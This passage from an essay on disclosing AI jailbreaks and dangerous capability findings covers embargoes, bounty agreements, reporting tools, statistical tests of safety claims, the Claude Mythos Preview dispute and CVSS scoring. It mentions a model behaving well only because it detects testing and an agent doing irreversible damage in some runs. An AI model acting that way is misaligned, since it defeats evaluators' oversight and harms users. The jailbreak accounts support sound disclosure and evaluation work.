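A jailbreak may also work on models from several competing companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw, so the finder has to tell each company separately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement for its members to share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

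The hardest case is when people have already downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The developer can release a safer version, but an attacker can keep the old one. An embargo gives companies that host the model time to add filters. Once they have done so, secrecy may still slow down attackers who don't know the technique, but waiting longer won't make publishing safer.

### Finding someone to tell

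Until recently, people who found flaws in AI systems often had nobody to report them to. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) described the reporting of AI harms as ad hoc in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*. Axios reported in *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in its chatbot's output.

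Reporting channels now exist, but they are inconsistent. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, nine have some route to public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The forms range from seven questions to 53. Most identify the model only by name, although developers said they also need to know the version and how the finder accessed it, because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product.

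Only two of the forms, CERT/CC's and Google's, include a question about whether the finder has already published or is about to. The omission from the others is strange, because a developer cannot plan a repair without knowing how long the finding will stay secret.

Their remedy, FLARE-AI, is a free reporting tool that accepts every kind of flaw, an approach Longpre and others favoured in 2025. The finder first states whether anyone has suffered harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the finder answers at least six questions and can send the same report to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. By default the tool keeps no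 copy. It is designed to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only the public part.

FLARE-AI would spare finders a lot of duplicated work. Longpre and colleagues have tried early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending a dangerous jailbreak to many recipients is also risky because, as CISA warns, an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. FLARE-AI delivers reports without assessing them, so a developer can still call a report trivial.

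Longpre and colleagues describe one experiment in which an independent panel handled disputes. At the 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, participants tested a model against a written statement of its purpose and limits, and had to support their reports statistically. The experiment shows that this arrangement can work at an organised event, where the organisers have fixed the rules and the model beforehand, but a company facing an unexpected report has neither advantage.

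### What companies ask finders to sign

The main disclosure channels differ a good deal in who can use them and what the finder must keep secret. Much of the detail comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have a stake in disclosure because Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

| Channel | What it accepts | Who can report | When the finder may publish |
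|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general security policy | Ordinary security flaws, with an email address for jailbreaks | Almost anyone | After written notice from Anthropic |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons bounties | Jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Only with the company's consent |
| Anthropic's HackerOne programme for Fable 5 | Cyber jailbreaks of that model | Anyone, unpaid | Once the finder and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |

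A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. It is unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic launched the Fable 5 programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, after the government lifted its order. The programme requires no confidentiality agreement, and people who find a jailbreak may also report it to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, not the level of risk, explains why Anthropic is so much more open about cyber jailbreaks than about weapons. The timing of the launch is consistent with that explanation, but there is also a good reason to treat the two differently.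 A defender can repair the software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, while instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt. That justifies keeping the model's answers secret indefinitely, but not hiding the fact that someone got past the safeguards, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

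Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, though Longpre and colleagues found that Google's bounty programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

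### Whether an embargo buries the finding

A vendor can use an embargo to bury a finding. It decides how serious the report is, asks the finder to stay quiet, and either does nothing or repairs the flaw without telling anyone. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers also have a legal motive, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them later. They offer no direct evidence that this explains any particular silence, and silence from an understaffed safety team would look the same from outside.

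Defenders of embargoes reply that a deadline and a coordinator prevent this, and there is evidence that they do for software. Google Project Zero (2019), in a page it has since updated, counts ten extensions in 2,103 cases. It says that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often. These are Google's own figures, and two vendors are a small sample, but the small number of extensions at least shows that vendors could not expect to get more time by asking. If a vendor ignores a report from CERT/CC, CERT/CC sends a reminder and then publishes the notice anyway.

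The reply doesn't help a finder who has signed one of the weapons-bounty agreements, because that finder cannot publish without permission, however long the company takes. Anthropic will soon give other people 30 or 45 days to deal with flaws it finds in their software. Yet its own *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) requires people who find flaws in Anthropic's systems to wait for written notice before they publish. The policy says Anthropic fully supports their right to publish, but it sets no deadline for that notice. CISA's guide tells suppliers to avoid blanket restrictions of this kind, including non-disclosure agreements.

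Adding a deadline to these agreements would help, but a deadline works because the finder can carry out the threat to publish. If the jailbreak still works on day 45, publishing it would be dangerous, so the developer can guess that the coordinator will let the date pass.

A better arrangement would set separate dates for disclosing that a report exists and for disclosing the method. Google has been trying something similar since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publicly names the vendor, the product and the date when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. CERT/CC advises against releasing partial information ("Don't tease") because a skilled person who hears that a feature has a flaw can often find it. This objection is weaker for jailbreaks because attackers already assume that every model has some, so they learn little from a notice that one exists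 unless it also hints at the technique. Such a notice would make a report much harder to suppress, although readers still couldn't tell whether the finder or the developer was right about the jailbreak's severity.

If Amazon and Anthropic had agreed to an ordinary 45-day embargo from 11 June in the Fable 5 case, it would have ended on 26 July. By 30 June, Anthropic had a classifier that blocked the technique, though the company might have worked more slowly without the pressure of a government order. The agreement would not have stopped officials from acting once they heard about the finding, or settled whether Amazon should inform them. Some laws require developers to report certain incidents to governments, but those requirements are separate from a private embargo.

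### Legal protection for the finder

Looking for flaws can be illegal. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act can apply to someone who breaks into a system to report a problem. Companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow their rules. Under CISA's sample wording, the company agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised and to make that authorisation known if a third party sues the researcher.

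Jailbreak finders often fall outside these promises. Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually breaks its terms of use, and Anthropic's security policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. In the same policy, Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, so it probably does not want to sue the people who send them. But finders cannot be sure, because the written promise covers only research that follows the policy, and Anthropic judges whether the finder acted in good faith. The promise also does not specify whether Anthropic may close the finder's account.

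A law can protect finders more reliably than a company's promise, but it may not suit this problem any better. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* describes a 2016 French law that protects people who report in good faith to the national cybersecurity agency, provided they report to nobody else. Someone whose jailbreak worked on five companies' models could lose that protection by warning the companies. The European Union will require makers of digital products to have a disclosure policy by December 2027, but a policy that leaves out jailbreaks would do little to protect the people who find them.

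### HAWK, where publication was safe

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed a serious flaw in HAWK with almost none of these difficulties. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine, and its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of review by NIST, the US standards agency. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, found a better attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to break, but needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended.

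Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, consulted academics, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the full method with working code and coordinated an announcement on NIST's public mailing list. The private period lasted four to eight weeks. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication.

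Publication was safe mainly because nobody was using HAWK, so an attacker who read the paper had nothing to attack. The flaw also did not affect the other schemes NIST was considering. Withdrawing HAWK solved the problem completely, which no classifier can do for a jailbreak. NIST had invited the public to look for this kind of flaw, so qualified people on a mailing list were already waiting for the result.

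It was also easy to check. Anyone with the paper could follow the mathematics and run the code without access to Claude or permission from Anthropic. On the same day, Anthropic published a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, and that result was harder to check. Nobody can run the attack because it needs an impossible amount of data, and two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct.

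If Claude had found a practical attack on the full AES, Anthropic could have told the right people in the same order, but those people could not have withdrawn the cipher the next day. CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* notes that Anthropic has not worked out how anyone should respond to such a flaw in a system that already protects critical infrastructure.

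## Testing a claim without publishing it

Unlike the attack on HAWK, a dangerous jailbreak has to stay within a small group of testers, and everyone else has to rely on their report. The same goes for any claim about a model that few people can use. With a good private test, testers can answer the first three of the four questions: whether the finding reproduces, what it unlocks, and how far that goes beyond the baseline.

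### What to measure

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, separates three things that people often treat as one: a model's knowledge, how well it resists requests, and how harmful its answers are. Each is misleading alone, because a model may have hazardous knowledge but refuse to share it, or refuse almost every request but give usable answers to the few it accepts. The three scores are also in different units, so adding them would be meaningless.

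In a dispute, the finder will probably cite the harm in one answer and the developer will cite the refusal rate. Both can be right, but neither measures uplift, which an adjudicator most needs to know. Measuring uplift requires comparing what people can do with the model to what they can do without it.

### A controlled comparison

The testers begin by reproducing the finding. They need the exact version of the model and safeguards that the finder used, and a closed setting where only they can read the prompts and answers. They also need to try more than once. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, reports that one leading model did irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs of the same task. A single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. A developer who tries a reported jailbreak once and sees it fail therefore has little evidence that it doesn't work.

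Next, the testers give the same tasks to weaker public models and to people with ordinary tools, such as a code scanner. They have to keep everything else equal, which is hard. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two academic benchmarks that ask a model to turn a known software flaw into an exploit, or working attack. ExploitBench gives every model the same supporting software and up to 300 turns. ExploitGym gives every model the same prompts and two hours, but runs each one in the software its developer recommends. ExploitBench's method may handicap a model that works badly with the shared software, while ExploitGym's measures the software along with the model. An adjudicator with enough money should try both.

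Graders then judge the outputs without knowing which model or tool produced them. A grader who knows that an answer came from a model in the news may overrate its danger, and one who works for the developer may underrate it. Removing the model's name won't help much if graders can recognize its style, so someone should put all the answers into one format and shuffle them. The test should also include tasks with nothing to find, such as a program whose makers have already fixed the flaw. Otherwise a model that reports a flaw every time will get a perfect score.

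All the answers also need the same grading method. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, compared how well 17 set-ups found one class of flaw, and Anthropic's Mythos came 15th. But Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* acknowledges that an AI judge graded Mythos's answers while a fixed matching rule graded the others. This difference in grading may explain some of the gap.

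ExploitBench tests exploits without a judge by running each one on flawed and repaired copies of the program. It repeats the harder checks under changed conditions so that a hard-coded answer fails. A computer cannot check a laboratory protocol this way, so blind grading matters more in biology.

### Harmless stand-ins

Testers can avoid handling the real hazard by using a harmless task that needs similar skills. In biology, this might be work on a harmless microbe. In cybersecurity, it is often exploiting a flaw that vendors have already repaired. ExploitGym contains 898 such flaws. People can discuss the results fairly openly, because an exploit for a repaired flaw is much less useful to an attacker.

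One problem with testing a model on known flaws is that it may have seen the solutions during training, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They turned to unknown flaws for this reason, and because Mythos Preview had become too good for most of their existing tests. Searching for unknown flaws avoids this problem but produces new hazardous evidence. A compromise is to use flaws that became public after the models' training data ended, as Anthropic did with 12 thefts from cryptocurrency contracts.

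Stand-ins can also be too easy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

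A stand-in task can also understate the danger. Barnett and Thiergart note that it may be too narrow, and that someone working without its limits may find an approach the testers never considered. If the finder and the developer agree on the stand-in tasks before anyone runs them, the loser will have a harder time objecting afterwards that the tasks were the wrong ones.

### What a clean result proves

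Suppose the testers try n times to get a dangerous result and fail every time. If the true chance of success on each try is p, and the tries are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

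If a model gives no dangerous answers in 100 trials, the upper bound on its rate of dangerous answers is about 3%. With 1,000 such trials, the bound is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the trials would have produced no dangerous answers less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that receives a million similar requests would still give about 3,000 dangerous answers.

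Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same reasoning to calculate in advance what a test can establish. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 trials with no harmful result, and existing public tests are large enough for that. For rare, catastrophic harms, Kaur finds that current tests are too small by several orders of magnitude.

A testing campaign can be an alternative to running more prompts. In Kaur's illustrative example, a campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one, so a single failure would cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts that produces harm at a rate of 0.1% from the worse model and 0.05% from the better one would need about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds as much. If the campaign succeeds equally often against safe and dangerous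 models, its failure is not evidence either way, however skilled the testers are. Nobody knows these rates for a real team, but an adjudicator could estimate them by mixing in models already known to have or lack the capability and measuring how often the team succeeds against each kind.

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the absence of a capability as a formal claim to test. They start from a threshold, the highest success rate that a policy can tolerate, and ask when k successes in n trials justify concluding that the true rate is lower. One of their methods checks results as they come in and stops testing once there is enough evidence, which saves up to 40% of the trials on average when the capability is absent. They also correct for testing many capabilities at once, since each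 extra test is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck. With ten capabilities and a 1% threshold, the simplest correction raises the requirement for each capability from 299 trials without a success to about 530. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

### What a 99% block rate means

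Anthropic said its new classifier for Fable 5 blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If a safeguard blocks exactly 99% of attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 1% for one attempt, 39% for 50 and 95% for 300.

Real attempts may not be independent. If 1% of prompts always work and the rest never do, an attacker who repeats one prompt 300 times has only a 1% chance of success, while one who tries 300 unrelated prompts has a 95% chance, and one who gets a working prompt from a friend succeeds immediately. A calculation that assumes independence can also overstate the risk because a developer can close an account after a few blocked attempts, or understate it because attackers learn from each refusal.

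The rule of three has the same weakness. Testers may learn little more from a thousand prompts that reword 20 basic ideas than from 20 prompts, and the upper bound for 20 clean trials is 14%. Kaur adds that a model might detect that it is being tested and behave well throughout. In that case, a longer test mostly measures the same decision again.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model seem less capable than it is, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo's first score on memory flaws. Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have to be better at elicitation than the attackers they are worried about. One way to get that advantage is to test a version of the model without safety training, which attackers can't obtain unless someone steals it.

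Companies have often done this badly. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares Anthropic's results on a set of AI research tasks with those of METR, an independent evaluator. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests and 0.51 in METR's. Google DeepMind raised its model's score on another test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Stein-Perlman admits to picking the worst examples, and Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Even so, differences this large could easily reverse a finding that a model is safe.

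He mainly complained that companies did not explain their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of the company's biology tests, yet OpenAI did not explain why it still thought the model fell short of its danger threshold. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice results with no human comparison. None of the companies made clear what result would have changed its mind.

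Since then, more outsiders seem to have seen the evidence, though the public may be seeing less of it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic's policy of April 2026 commits the company to publishing risk reports with few redactions and giving outside reviewers private versions, and that OpenAI describes testing by British and American government bodies. But they also cite a transparency index on which major developers averaged 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from the year before. The index covers much more than safety tests, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

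In a dispute over uplift, bad elicitation of the baseline, an older model, matters as much as bad elicitation of the new model. Someone who wants the uplift to look small will work hard to elicit the baseline's capabilities, while someone who wants it to look large will prompt it carelessly. An adjudicator could use these opposing incentives by giving both sides the same budget and letting the developer get the most out of the baseline while the finder gets the most out of the new model.

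### Reporting a test that nobody else can repeat

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts. Its checklist has six parts: the threat the test is relevant to, how the testers built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, the results, the baseline, and how they interpreted the findings. A report should state the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how many times the testers ran the test, and how often human graders agreed.

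The most useful items for settling a dispute concern how results are interpreted. STREAM asks what results would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, whether the testers committed to those conditions in advance, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results mean. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company should give it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could score well by thoroughly describing a bad test.

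Vishwarupe and colleagues want the NeurIPS conference to go further and limit what authors may claim when they withhold evidence. Authors would list each safety claim in a paper, along with its scope and the evidence needed to check it. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
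| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, and never a conclusion that a model is safe to release |

Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, so authors could not call something secret merely to avoid the work of releasing it.

NeurIPS controls only the papers it publishes, and companies make most of these claims in their own reports. But the principle would also be useful in disputes, and could apply to every party. When an unnamed White House official said that the NSA had "verified" Amazon's finding, the public couldn't check this, so the remark would count as background under this principle. The principle works less well when evidence is so dangerous that its holder won't show it even to a confidential panel, because the claim then carries little weight. A conference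 can accept that, but a government worried about an imminent attack may not want to.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one experiment it turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so only twice in several hundred attempts. Over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld most of the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of them.

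*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, complained that Anthropic was in effect saying "trust us". Other sceptics ran tests, the best known by Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells AI tools for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code, and showed it to eight small, cheap models. All eight recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD.

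Then a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the test with six models, three times each, and only one correctly labelled the code as safe every time. He published the result and argued that a good system around the model would filter out such mistakes. It might, but without that filter his original result is much less impressive.

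Fort also said he had not tested whether small models could find the flaws in a whole program or build working exploits. People who cited him were often less careful about these limits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, points out that his OpenBSD prompt hinted at the cause of the flaw.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file instead. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used a coding agent, a program that lets a model work through code in many steps. Their results on the OpenBSD flaw differ greatly, even for the same model.

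| Tester | What the models were given | Result on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE | The relevant code and a hint | One of eight small models explained it fully |
| Semgrep | The relevant function | Opus 4.6 fully right in 1 run of 8, mostly right in the other 7 |
| Semgrep | The whole file | Opus 4.6 wrong in all 8 runs |
| Vidoc | Code to scan with a coding agent | Opus 4.6 right in 3 runs of 3, GPT-5.4 in none |

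Chance alone is unlikely to explain the two extreme Opus results. No successes in eight runs suggests a true rate below 31%, while three successes in three suggests one above 37%. The testers' set-ups or scoring probably differed in a way that mattered. Semgrep therefore showed that a simple prompt was not enough, but not that Opus 4.6 lacked the ability. Vidoc already knew which software contained a flaw, which saved it a great deal of searching.

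Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices. Someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl for him and sent a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing". He added that earlier AI tools had already prompted two or three hundred repairs, so Mythos could find only the flaws that remained. A fair comparison would run every tool on the same version of curl from before those repairs. However, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported at the end of June that AISLE had found 6 of 18 recently disclosed curl flaws, and some of those were probably in the code that Mythos had scanned.

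Results from Firefox suggest the opposite. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. This isn't a controlled comparison either, because Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is the most useful review because it separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests on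 which both models scored close to the maximum.

Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was than older models at finding flaws. In May, serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them.

The evidence for a big advance in exploitation is strong. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took full control of the target program for 21 of 41 flaws, and no other model using the same software did so for any. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results. AISI's independent test also supports the claim, although its most quoted figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true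 rate as low as 9%, and Opus 4.6 completed it in none of ten, which is compatible with a rate as high as 26%. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is better evidence because it uses every attempt.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of how well models find flaws comes from Anthropic, where Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 once each on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6, and gained full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 gained control of none. This supports a real improvement in finding flaws, but the comparison doesn't account for price. Mythos Preview costs more per run, so an attacker with a fixed budget could run Opus 4.6 more often.

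Much of the argument came from people with a commercial interest. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc are all security companies, and Schneier advises AISLE, according to the penetration tester's essay. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. That could be true even if the model is as dangerous as Anthropic says.

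Sceptics had also asked how often the model raised false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argued that without that figure nobody could tell whether the showcased flaws were typical. In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical.

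In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. A withdrawn finding is not necessarily a false alarm, but Garrity reasonably asks how so many withdrawals fit with Anthropic's claim that over 90% of findings are real. Only about a tenth of the model's findings had reached the ledger.

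The ledger also shows that Claude rated flaws as more severe than the software's maintainers did. Where both ratings were available, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Yet in April, Anthropic's contractors had given exactly the same rating as Claude in 89% of 198 cases. If the contractors saw Claude's rating before giving their own, it may have influenced them. Maintainers know best whether an attacker can reach the flawed code, but they may also prefer not to call their own mistakes critical.

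## Scoring severity: from software flaws to jailbreaks

Software maintainers and the people who report flaws to them have long argued about how severe those flaws are. Since 2005 they have had a standard severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic modeled its proposed jailbreak scale on CVSS, so the older system's record is a good guide to what a score can do in a dispute.

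### An identifier and a score

CVSS rates how bad a software flaw is, from 0 to 10, and belongs to a US non-profit called FIRST, as Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* explains. It is easily confused with CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw an identifier so that everyone can be sure they mean the same one. The catastrophic Log4Shell flaw, for example, is CVE-2021-44228, and a trivial bug gets the same kind of identifier.

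In version 3.1, which is still widely used, the scorer answers eight questions about a flaw. Each answer except the one about scope has a numerical value, though some of the values for privileges depend on scope. The answers for Log4Shell are about as bad as they can be.

| Question | Answer for Log4Shell | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? (AV) | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
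| How complex is the attack? (AC) | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What privileges does it need? (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| Must a user do something? (UI) | No | 0.85 |
| Can the damage spread beyond the flawed component? (Scope) | Yes | Selects the formula |
| How much confidentiality is lost? (C) | High | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost? (I) | High | 0.56 |
| How much availability is lost? (A) | High | 0.56 |

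The first four answers give the exploitability:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 3.89

The last three give an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) = 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915

If the damage stays within the flawed component, the impact is 6.42 × ISS. If it can spread, as with Log4Shell, the formula is stranger:

Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.05

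The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if the damage can spread, then capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. For Log4Shell this is 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) = 10.7, which the cap reduces to 10.0. A flaw with no impact scores 0, however easy it is to exploit. Scores of 9.0 to 10.0 are called critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

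Changing just one answer, to say that the attack is highly complex, would lower AC to 0.44 and the score to 9.0. A second flaw in the same software, CVE-2021-45046, which its maintainers found days later, also ended up with a score of 9.0. They first rated it 3.7 because they thought an attacker could only use it to disrupt a program, and raised the score when researchers showed that an attacker could do much more. The formula was the same both times, and it could not detect that the first answers were wrong.

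Version 4.0, published in November 2023, replaces the scope question with separate questions about damage to the flawed system and to other systems. It also adds a question about whether the attack depends on particular conditions in the target. FIRST replaced the equation with a lookup table, under which Log4Shell still scores 10.0. To build the table, FIRST sorted roughly 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts rank the groups by severity. This makes it clearer that the scores rest on expert opinion, which also lay behind constants such as 7.52 in the equation.

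### Disputing an entry

Hundreds of companies and other organisations can assign CVE identifiers. If a vendor thinks an entry does not describe a flaw, it first asks the organisation that assigned the identifier to correct or reject the entry. It can then appeal to the body that supervises that organisation, called a Root, and after that to a Top-Level Root. If the disagreement persists, the entry can stay in the catalogue with a "disputed" tag and links to what each side has published, and the CVE Program takes no position on who is right.

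Somebody obtained a CVE identifier for an old bug in curl that could make the program wait the wrong length of time before retrying. The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores to CVE entries, rated the bug 9.8. In 2023, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked for the entry to be rejected. It was tagged "disputed" instead, and the database later cut the score to 3.3.

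A swing of 6.5 points on a ten-point scale is embarrassing, but people caught the error because curl's code is public and anyone could see what the bug did. A "disputed" tag would also be useful for jailbreaks and would reveal nothing dangerous. Readers would learn that the developer and the finder disagree, but would have no code to examine.

### Whether trained scorers agree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users online, asking them to score common types of flaw, including the top three on a well-known list of dangerous weaknesses. The participants disagreed on several of the questions. When 59 of them scored the same flaws again later, 68% changed their severity ratings.

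I would expect some disagreement between strangers, who may imagine different software when they read the same description.

It is harder to excuse people for contradicting their own scores than for disagreeing with each other. However, the participants answered a questionnaire without the software in front of them, so they may do better at work. Most of them knew about the scoring system's problems and still found it useful.

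Other evidence is more favorable to CVSS. *Can the Common Vulnerability Scoring System be Trusted?* (Johnson, Lagerström and colleagues, 2018) compared the scores in five vulnerability databases and found them fairly consistent, except on a few of the questions. But database maintainers can look at each other's published scores, while the survey participants scored alone. The survey is probably the closer parallel to a disputed jailbreak, because the few people who see the evidence will have no earlier scores to consult.

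In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues point out that the answers are only rankings, such as low and high, and that nobody has justified turning them into numbers to multiply and add. A half-point difference between two flaws' scores may therefore mean nothing.

### Adding probability and a decision

A base score describes what a flaw could do, and most flaws are never used in an attack. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random.

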